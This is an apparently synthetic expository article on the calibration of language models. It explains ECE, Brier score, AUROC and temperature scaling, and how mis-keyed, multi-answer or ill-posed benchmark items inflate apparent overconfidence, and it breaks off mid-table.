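# Calibration of language models on benchmark questions with wrong or ambiguous answer keys

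## Confidence, answer keys and what calibration means

A language model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. The idea is older than machine learning. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Calibration matters for language models because people use confidence to decide which answers to check. A hospital might accept a model's confident answers and send the doubtful ones to a specialist, which is safe only if the confidence values are accurate.

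To measure calibration, researchers need many questions with known answers. They usually take them from a benchmark, a public set of questions with an answer key (a list of reference answers). But answer keys contain mistakes, and some questions have several right answers or none. When a model's confidence doesn't match its score on such a benchmark, the cause may be the model, the key or the question.

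### Three ways of reading confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the model's confidence directly from the probabilities of the option letters. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the widely used MMLU benchmark, includes a sample question about three lights that start together and blink at intervals of two, three and five seconds. The task is to count how many times they come on together in seven minutes, including the very beginning and the very end. The lights coincide every 30 seconds, so they come on together 14 times after the start and 15 times in all, which is option B. If a model gives the token "B" a probability of 0.85, its confidence in that answer is 0.85.

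Free-form answers are harder. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, give the standard formula, in which the confidence in an answer s to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

C(x, s) = ∏ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks with every added token, so a long answer gets a tiny value even when the model is highly confident in it. Many researchers therefore correct for length. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", also split the probability between them.

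Measuring agreement among sampled answers avoids both difficulties. Models normally pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a researcher can ask the same question ten times and count how often each answer appears. If seven of the ten answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) uses answers grouped by meaning in this way. The method needs no access to the model's internal probabilities, but it takes ten runs instead of one.

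A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "90% sure", and use that number directly. This is often called verbalized confidence. The three readings can differ for the same model on the same question, so a calibration result applies to a model together with a way of reading its confidence.

### How a benchmark marks an answer

To mark a multiple-choice answer, a program finds the letter in the model's reply and compares it with the key, but researchers still have to make decisions, such as how to mark a reply with no readable letter. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a run of 49 model versions on all 14,042 MMLU test questions, which limited each reply to 16 tokens and counted replies without a readable letter as incorrect. Most of the replies without a readable letter were wordy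 answers cut off by the limit, so they were counted as errors even though the model had not reached a choice.

Short written answers need a judge, which is now usually another language model. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the foundations of early literacy in English and Kiswahili, three models judged each short answer and the majority decided. All three agreed on 97.0% of the judged answers in Kiswahili and 92.1% in English, so about one in thirteen English answers was graded by a two-to-one vote.

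Graders also make mistakes. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong gives the example of a grader that rejects "4.00" because the key has "4". In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded answers on six physics benchmarks. Faults in the benchmarks themselves accounted for 63% of the audited error cases, but grader errors dominated on two of the six, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. Grader errors and wrong keys both cause right answers to be recorded as errors, so a calibration measurement can't separate them.

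### From the definition to a number

The usual definition of calibration is

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every value of p.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, write the same condition as Pr(Y\* = Ŷ | max f(X) = p) = p. Here f(X) is the model's set of probabilities for a question X, Ŷ is the answer with the highest probability, and Y\* is the "gold standard", the label that the dataset treats as right. Truth does not appear in the formula. Liu and colleagues are explicit about this: they use the word "correctness" for convenience and tell the reader to take it as the gold label of whatever task is at hand. What researchers estimate in practice is therefore

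P(answer matches the key | confidence = p).

The two probabilities are certain to be equal only when the answer key is correct, the question has only one right answer and the grader marks responses correctly.

No benchmark has enough answers at a confidence of exactly 0.83 to count how many are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) gets around this by sorting answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Within each group one compares average confidence with accuracy, and then averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

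ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the number of answers in all. Take an invented model that has answered twenty questions.

| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Answers matching the key | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 5 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
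| 0.8 to 1 | 10 | 0.95 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is (5/20 × 0.10) + (5/20 × 0.10) + (10/20 × 0.15) = 0.125. On average, the model's confidence is 12.5 percentage points away from its accuracy. The model is underconfident in the lowest group and overconfident in the other two, but the ECE doesn't show this because it uses the absolute value of each gap.

Suppose one of the two answers marked wrong in the top group was actually right, and the key was in error. Correcting the key raises that group's accuracy to 0.90, which reduces the gap to 0.05 and the ECE to 0.075, although the model has not changed. A single item has a large effect here because there are only twenty answers. On a benchmark of thousands, it would take hundreds of errors in the key to change the ECE as much.

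A reliability diagram shows the same information by plotting accuracy against confidence, with one bar or point per group. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. In the example, the low group would sit above the diagonal at (0.30, 0.40), and the other two would sit below it at (0.70, 0.60) and (0.95, 0.80).

The ECE has known weaknesses even when every key is right. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, point out that overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group can cancel out. They also note that confidence values cluster near 1, so one or two groups typically account for most of the ECE. Narrower groups would reduce the cancelling, but each would hold fewer answers, making its accuracy estimate noisier. One of their remedies is to set the group boundaries so that every group holds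 the same number of answers.

The root-mean-square calibration error instead squares each gap, takes the weighted average and then takes the square root. For the twenty answers this gives √(0.25 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.0225) = √0.01625, or about 0.127. It gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does, and for the same groups it is never smaller than the ECE. Nixon and colleagues prefer squared gaps because they found that calibration measures using them ranked recalibration methods more consistently.

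### Scores that test something else

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and it can be computed without grouping the answers. The outcome is 1 if an answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, so a lower score is better. If every answer in the example has the average confidence of its group, the Brier score is 0.216. Of this, 0.016 is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error. The remaining 0.200 comes from the mixture of right and wrong answers inside each group, and better calibration alone would not remove it.

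The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is q and the model reports p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. The ECE does not similarly reward a model for distinguishing questions it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. Thirteen of the twenty answers in the example match the key, so a model that got the same thirteen right and reported 0.65 every time would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Its Brier score would be 0.228, worse than the original model's. However, Nixon and colleagues observe that training a model on a proper score does not guarantee calibrated confidence.

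AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is what chance would give. The example has 13 × 7 = 91 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Counting ties as half, the right answer ranks higher in 63 of them, so the AUROC is 0.69. Halving every confidence value would leave the AUROC unchanged because the order stays the same, but it would raise the ECE from 0.125 to about 0.29 if the three groups were kept.

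So a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, OpenAI's gpt-4o had the best ECE because its nearly constant confidence happened to match its nearly constant accuracy. Ranking can also get worse while a model appears more certain. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), model agents consulted one another on 11,094 medical questions. With Qwen3-32B, unanimous votes rose from 67.6% to 94.2% of questions, while the AUROC of agreement as a sign of a wrong final answer fell from 0.65 to 0.53, close to chance.

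All of these measures use the answer key to determine which answers are correct. Switching measures therefore does not remove the effect of a bad key, although the effect may look different.

### Flawed items

A flawed item is a benchmark question where a model's answer can differ from the answer key without being wrong. There are three kinds.

A mis-keyed item is a well-posed question with a wrong key. One MMLU question asks how the import of a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). The correct option is that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, but the key is that both fall. The mistake is easy to make because textbooks write GDP as consumption plus investment plus government spending plus exports minus imports, and the minus sign suggests that an import lowers the total. The St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018) explains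 why it does not. Someone who buys an imported car for $30,000 adds $30,000 to consumption, and subtracting $30,000 under imports takes that amount out again. GDP counts domestic production, on which the purchase has no direct effect. All twelve models in a recent comparison chose the correct option, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), and all twelve were wrong against the original key. The more confident a model was, the more overconfident it would have looked. Other keys are wrong for simpler reasons. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) mentions cases in which the original source gives B as the answer and MMLU has C.

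A multi-answer item is a clear question with several valid answers, and it is flawed if the key accepts only one of them. Tomov and colleagues give the example of asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, where Elsa and Anna are both correct. To estimate how likely each answer is, they counted how often the facts occur together in text. They found 188 cases for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives shares of 0.67 and 0.33. Their dataset keeps both answers, whereas with a key that lists only "Elsa", every "Anna" would be marked wrong.

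An ill-posed item does not have a single correct answer as written. For example, "Who won the championship in 2024?" omits the sport and the league, so even a model that knew every result from that year could not tell which one the answer key refers to. Unlike the *Frozen* question, where any princess is a correct answer, this question has no correct answer until the missing information is supplied. Other ill-posed items contradict themselves, refer to a missing passage, or offer no correct option.

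Researchers who audit benchmarks don't all draw these lines in the same place. In one audit, done for the medical-question study *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 examined 612 answer keys without seeing any other model's answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined every complaint and upheld 125. Of those questions, 25 were mis-keyed (22 had wrong keys and 3 had outdated ones), 37 had an equally defensible alternative answer, and 63 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Most of the 612 were questions that the leading models disagreed on or that every model got wrong, so the count can't be used to estimate how common flaws are. Only a fifth of the flaws in this sample were mis-keyed answers, which suggests that "wrong keys" is a poor shorthand for the whole problem.

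### Two kinds of uncertainty

The kinds of flawed item matter for calibration because they bear differently on what a model could know. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and better training or more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or its answers, and even a perfect model would have it. Tomov and colleagues make the distinction exact. Let p\* be the true distribution over answers and p the model's distribution. Then

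CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

The cross-entropy on the left side is the total uncertainty. The entropy of the true distribution, H(p\*), is the aleatoric part. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the epistemic part and measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

For the *Frozen* question, the aleatoric part is about 0.63 (in natural-log units) whatever the model does. A model that gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33 has no epistemic uncertainty, while one that gives Elsa 0.95 and Anna 0.05 looks much surer but has an epistemic part of about 0.39. When a question has one right answer, as most calibration research implicitly assumes, H(p\*) is zero and all the uncertainty is epistemic.

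Researchers classify ambiguous wording differently. Liu and colleagues count it as aleatoric because even a perfect model cannot answer "What is the capital of this country?" The tests in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) are likewise based on the assumption that a good measure of aleatoric uncertainty should be higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones. Tomov and colleagues treat ambiguous questions separately because the person asking can clarify them, whereas no clarification would change the fact that *Frozen* has more than one princess. The distinction has little practical effect on an ordinary benchmark because the model cannot ask for clarification.

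A mis-keyed item doesn't fit neatly into either category. The import question has one right answer, and a model may be able to give it. In classical machine learning, noise in the dataset counts as aleatoric, and a wrong key is noise in that sense. But this noise is in the marking, and an expert can remove it with little work.

### The question at issue

Suppose a model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.125 on a benchmark whose answer key nobody has fully checked. There are three ways to interpret this result. The first is that the model's confidence really is out of line with its accuracy and needs a remedy such as temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number. The second is that wrong keys create part of the error by marking confident right answers as mistakes. The third is that some questions have no single right answer, so even a perfect key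 would not provide a calibration target for them.

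## The case that calibration error measures the model

Researchers have usually attributed calibration error to the forecaster. This is a safe assumption for weather forecasts, because whether it rained doesn't depend on an answer key that someone wrote. The measures researchers now apply to language models come from this forecasting tradition, as does the view that a high ECE means the model's confidence needs correcting.

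### From weather forecasts to neural networks

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the Brier score in 1950. Allan Murphy, also a meteorologist, later split it into parts, one of which is the squared calibration error. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster with coherent probabilities, who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must assign probability 1 to being well calibrated in the long run. A badly calibrated forecaster therefore has reason to doubt the assumptions behind the forecasts.

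Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two possible answers. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported that this was no longer true. They compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

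The same pattern appeared on other image datasets and on collections of news articles and film reviews, where most networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%. Guo and colleagues tried several remedies that leave the trained network alone and adjust only its output. The simplest, temperature scaling, worked best on images and about as well as the others on text. A classifier computes a raw score z for each possible answer and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T, so that the confidence becomes

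max_k exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the scores for three answers are 4, 1 and 0. The top answer has a probability of 0.94 with T = 1 and 0.74 with T = 2. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Researchers pick the value of T that gives the lowest loss on held-out labelled examples, and the search takes a fraction of a second.

| Dataset | Network | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
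|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| Bird species | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 News (articles) | Averaging network, 3 layers | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters (articles) | Averaging network, 3 layers | 0.85% | 0.91% |

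Temperature scaling failed to help only on Reuters, where the ECE was already below 1%. More flexible methods gained little. One fits a separate multiplier for each category, and the fitted multipliers came out nearly equal. Another, with thousands of parameters, overfitted so badly that the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 rose to 25.49%. The scores in these networks therefore seem to be too large by roughly the same factor everywhere. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective correction to apply after training.

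Guo and colleagues trace the excess confidence to training, which reduces a loss equal to −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the labelled answer. If the network already classifies an example correctly, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the answer. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by making the network more confident. On new images, some of its answers are wrong, and extra confidence in those answers raises the loss. In one CIFAR-100 run, the loss on test images rose late in training while the share of misclassified images fell from 29% to 27%. Deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE, as did networks trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), although Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown causes.

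The ECEs of LeNet and the ResNet differed by almost 12 percentage points on the same CIFAR-100 labels, and label errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference. The success of temperature scaling is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels used to fit T come from the same source as the test labels. If some of them are wrong, the fitted temperature will lower the network's confidence to compensate.

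### Newer networks and doubts about the ECE

The trend that Guo and colleagues found did not continue. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The newest designs, such as the vision transformer, were both more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than older networks, and they stayed better calibrated after temperature scaling. The amount of training data hardly mattered. One network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images had an ECE after temperature scaling of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. These results fit the view that calibration error measures the model, since calibration changed with the network's design while the test labels stayed the same.

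Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) made a more serious criticism of the ECE itself in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. They proved that grouping answers can never raise the measured calibration error and often lowers it. They then recalibrated an ImageNet classifier and measured its error with increasing numbers of groups. With 15 groups, the number Guo and colleagues had used, the error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer groups showed that it was at least twice as high. The low errors reported after temperature scaling are therefore probably underestimates.

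A second bias has the opposite effect, because noise in small groups raises the ECE. Minderer and colleagues show that this bias is larger for less accurate models. In their data, accurate models looked better or worse calibrated than inaccurate ones depending on the number of groups.

How much a correction appears to help also depends on how the error is averaged. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each confidence value with the accuracy of held-out predictions that had similar confidence. On ImageNet it cut the ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but the error computed separately for each category of image fell only from 0.224 to 0.181.

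These results are good reasons to distrust small differences between models, but they do not account for a large gap. The bias that Kumar and colleagues describe makes the measured error smaller than the true error, and the noise shrinks as the number of answers grows.

### Language models before and after post-training

A language model's training has two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model's calibration often differs sharply before and after post-training.

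In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU and several other benchmarks, the largest models' confidence was close to their accuracy. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases. The answer keys were the same for every model, so they don't explain why the larger ones were better calibrated.

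Calibration also depended on the question's format, and was best when the questions had lettered options and followed a few worked examples. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell because the models chose that option too rarely. The replacement may not make sense for a question with no unique answer, but they judged that it did for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

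"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also tested models trained with RLHF. They looked badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three different evaluations. If the miscalibration had come mainly from mistakes in the answer keys, it would be a coincidence for the same temperature to work on all three.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison. GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a subset of MMLU before post-training, but its calibration on the same subset was much worse afterward. The questions and the key had not changed, so the difference must come from how post-training changed the model. The first result is a little less impressive because OpenAI's plots include the probabilities of all four options, and many of these are low probabilities for plainly wrong options. The ECE defined earlier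 is a harder test because it counts only the chosen answer.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the comparison to free-form answers. They ran more than 650 evaluations on two mathematics and two factual datasets, and measured confidence by the agreement among 50 sampled answers to each question. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, whereas post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found significant overconfidence after DPO in a Llama 3.1 model.

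Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation for why base models are calibrated. Suppose a base model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident. Moving some probability away from its favoured answer in those cases would reduce its loss. Pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss on them. They do not prove that pretraining reaches this point, which is a plausible assumption with partial support. Reinforcement learning and DPO optimize other objectives, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration after them.

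The theory also predicts miscalibration when a model reasons at length, because the model can't predict its answer before it has done the reasoning. Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics problems were indeed miscalibrated, in that they were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, although it made up only a modest share of the 50 sampled answers. Wrong keys are a poor explanation for this underconfidence, because they usually lower measured accuracy, which makes a model look overconfident.

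*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) gives further evidence, using a pretrained model instead of labelled answers to correct the confidence of a post-trained model. With the small model Gemma-3-12B as the guide, the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. On a set of medical questions, the ECE of a version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 25.2% to 5.4%. Because the correction used no answer key, it could not learn a key's mistakes, as ordinary temperature scaling might. It removed about two-thirds of GPT-4o's measured error, which suggests that most of the error came from the model. The remaining 7.0% ECE could come from the model or the key.

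A model's confidence still carries information after post-training. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, studied 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities were consistently miscalibrated, but in models that did well on the questions, wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones. More accurate models ranked their answers better, but accuracy did not correlate with calibration error. General overconfidence would produce this pattern, because it leaves the order of the probabilities largely intact. But the ranking was far from perfect, so some of the confident "errors" could still be due to wrong answer keys.

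### Published errors for recent models

The largest published calibration errors come from very hard questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of expert-level academic questions on which each model gives a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. All the leading models had low accuracy and a high root-mean-square calibration error, which the paper takes as a sign of hallucination, or confidently stating falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that most models had calibration errors above 70% on this benchmark. A model that gives 80% confidence on every question and answers 10% of them correctly would have an error of 70%.

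*Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects to the word "hallucination" here, because a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that answers everything correctly and reports 0% has an error of 100%. The objection is sound, but it concerns what calibration error shows about false statements and does not make the stated confidence any more accurate. A later section examines a more serious complication, which is how the benchmark's designers chose their questions.

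Calibration varies widely among models from 2026. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six laboratories. The average stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was about 98%, but its answers were right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary condition and mildly overconfident when the experimenters buried the relevant evidence.

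*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the Brier scores of fifteen models. Someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25% confidence would score 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The two best models scored about the same as a human tester, who got 0.105. On questions designed to be unknowable, models were often underconfident, reporting 25% even though they were right far more often.

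*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested a frontier model on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and had it estimate its chance of resolving each one. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine, or 10.3%. Of the eight conjectures to which it gave a probability between 0.80 and 0.89, it resolved three. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The AUROC was 0.71, so the estimates did help to identify the conjectures it could resolve. Open conjectures have no reference answers that could have been recorded wrongly, so this is unusually direct evidence of overconfidence. With only nine successes the exact rate is uncertain, but the upper end of the 95% interval is 18.5%, still far below the average estimate.

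### A preregistered study

For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) registered their analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most striking results afterwards. They tested eleven models, five of them marketed as reasoning models, on six sets of questions. Four sets covered trivia, science, reading comprehension and logic problems from a law-school admission test. In the fifth, the models judged answers supplied by the researchers, about half of which were false. For multiple-choice questions, each model stated a probability for every option.

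On average the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, but the gap varied widely between question sets. The models tended to be overconfident on the logic problems and the supplied answers, and underconfident on science and reading comprehension, where most were right more than 90% of the time. OpenAI's o3, for example, was 98% accurate on the science questions but 83% confident. Correcting wrong keys in that set would, if anything, raise o3's accuracy and widen the gap.

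For the sixth set, LifeEval, Michael and colleagues avoided an answer key altogether. Each question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. If the guess is k and the allowed distance is r, the true probability of success is

p = Σ S_i × q_i, for every age i from k − r to k + r

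Here S_i is the chance of surviving to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone of that age dies before their next birthday. Both come from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. The uncertainty about any one person's death is part of the score, so a model could be perfectly calibrated without being able to predict when each person will die.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The average ECE was 0.150 for the ordinary chat models and 0.037 for the reasoning models. Some models had probably learned the life tables in training. An automated judge found strong evidence of this in 22.3% of responses, but the pattern remained in the responses with no such evidence.

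LifeEval shows a substantial calibration error in the chat models that no answer key could have caused. The reasoning models had little error on LifeEval, but that doesn't mean they are calibrated elsewhere, since o3 is underconfident on science questions and most of what people ask is unlike a question about life expectancy.

### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), participants underestimated their chances of passing the easy first level of a task, which 87% passed, and overestimated their chances at the two harder levels. Language models show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), average confidence minus accuracy was higher on hard tasks than on standard tasks for all twelve models. It rose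 from 0.108 to 0.372 for the GPT model and from −0.025 to 0.196 for the Claude model.

Psychologists have long disagreed about what causes the effect. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues blamed the choice of questions. Quiz writers like questions with surprising answers, on which normally reliable clues mislead. When participants instead compared the populations of randomly chosen German cities, their overconfidence practically disappeared.

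In 1994, Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu pointed to random error as a source of apparent overconfidence. If reported confidence is a judgement plus noise, the answers with the highest confidence will include many whose noise happened to be positive, and their accuracy will fall short of the reported confidence. Noise also makes confidence follow difficulty too weakly. If confidence moves only half as far as accuracy, a person might be 80% confident on questions with 90% accuracy and 60% confident on questions with 50% accuracy. This is the hard-easy effect, and here it occurs without any general tendency toward overconfidence.

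Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson reviewed the experiments in 2000 and found very little support for a bias in judgement itself. They traced much of the effect to the way researchers calculate it. People can't be overconfident if they get every answer right, or underconfident if they get every answer wrong. Overconfidence is also measured as confidence minus accuracy, so unusually low accuracy on a set of questions both makes the questions look hard and increases measured overconfidence. Wrong keys would add to this problem, since they lower measured accuracy and make questions look harder than they are.

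How much of this dispute applies to models depends on the explanation. Random error in a model's confidence is still a fault of the model, because a user who reads "34%" when the real chance is below 10% is misled, whatever produced the number. The calculation problem does not fully apply to LifeEval either, because Michael and colleagues defined difficulty from the life tables before looking at any answers.

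Gigerenzer's point about the choice of questions is harder to dismiss. Benchmark designers want difficult questions, and calibration error on them may be much larger than on the questions people normally ask. The same applies to the conjecture study, in which every stated probability was at least 0.50. If the study had also included conjectures to which the model gave very low probabilities, the average gap might well have been smaller.

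The effect also makes temperature scaling, the usual remedy, less attractive. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence on every question, so it would reduce overconfidence on hard questions but worsen underconfidence on easy ones. Guo and colleagues could fix most of the error with a single temperature because they fitted and tested it on the same kind of data.

### One answer key, many models

Michael and colleagues made a comparison much like the one between LeNet and the ResNet. They compared all eleven models on the same 86 logic problems, keeping only those for which every model gave a readable answer.

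| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82% | 97% | −15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 97% | +1 point |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 45% | +26 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 34% | +55 points |

Two of these models matched the key on 83 of the 86 questions. They would be very unlikely to do so if the key were wrong on more than a few, since they would have to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote it. Errors in the key therefore explain almost none of the 55-point gap for Llama 3.1 8B.

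An earlier comparison on practice material for the US medical licensing exam is almost as clear. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when the models gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 55% of the time. The models were this confident on different sets of questions, so the keys may differ somewhat in quality. But for wrong keys to explain GPT-3.5's result, about two in five of its most confident answers would have to be correct but marked wrong, compared with hardly any of GPT-4's.

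The wording of the request can also change the result. In *Beyond Confidence*, the GPT model's average gap on standard tasks was 0.108 when it stated its confidence, but 0.004 when it estimated its success by rating its own ability. The tasks and reference answers were the same both times.

The size of the gaps supports the same conclusion. Errors in the answer key can't lower a model's measured accuracy by more than the share of questions they affect. For key errors alone to explain GPT-5.6-sol's 16-point gap, about one in six answers in the key would have to be wrong, all on questions the model had answered correctly. A 70-point error on Humanity's Last Exam would require most of the key to be wrong.

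A shared key can still affect models differently. On the MMLU question about imports, a model loses a mark for the correct answer and gains one for the textbook mistake. Wrong keys can therefore account for some of the difference between two models, and they are most likely to hurt the better one. This matters most when the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy is small. Gemini 2.5 Pro's excess confidence on the logic problems is little more than one question in 86, and Fable 5 was nearly calibrated in the ordinary condition of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. A gap of one or two points could come from the model or from a handful of wrong keys, and we can't tell which by comparing models on the same benchmark.

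## The case that wrong answer keys create part of the error

Calibration compares a model's confidence with its measured accuracy. Wrong answer keys can distort only the accuracy, because the model's confidence does not depend on the key. They usually lower the measured accuracy, which makes the model look more overconfident than it is. The size of this effect depends on how many keys are wrong, which questions they belong to and how accurate the model is.

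### The size of the false gap

Suppose every question has *K* options and exactly one correct answer. The model picks the correct option on a fraction *a* of the questions, and the key is wrong on a fraction *ε*. The key's errors are spread randomly across the questions and evenly across the *K* − 1 incorrect options.

The model gets a mark if it and the key are both right, which happens on a share a(1 − ε) of the questions. It also gets a mark if it and the key are both wrong and name the same option. When the model is wrong, the chance of this is ε/(K − 1). Therefore

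measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε/(K − 1)

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, derives the same formula for the answers in a single confidence group. If the model is perfectly calibrated, its average confidence is a. Subtracting the measured accuracy from a gives

false overconfidence = ε(Ka − 1)/(K − 1)

Suppose a benchmark has four-option questions and its answer key is wrong on 6.5% of them (a later section examines measured rates). If the key's errors are spread evenly over the three incorrect options, it will mark a given incorrect option as correct 2.17% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 95% then has a measured accuracy of 0.95 × 0.935 + 0.05 × 0.0217, or 88.9%. If its average confidence is 95%, it appears overconfident by 6.1 points, although its confidence matches its true accuracy.

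| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | False overconfidence | Share of recorded errors that are correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25.0% | 0.0 points | 2% |
| 40% | 38.7% | 1.3 points | 4% |
| 60% | 57.0% | 3.0 points | 9% |
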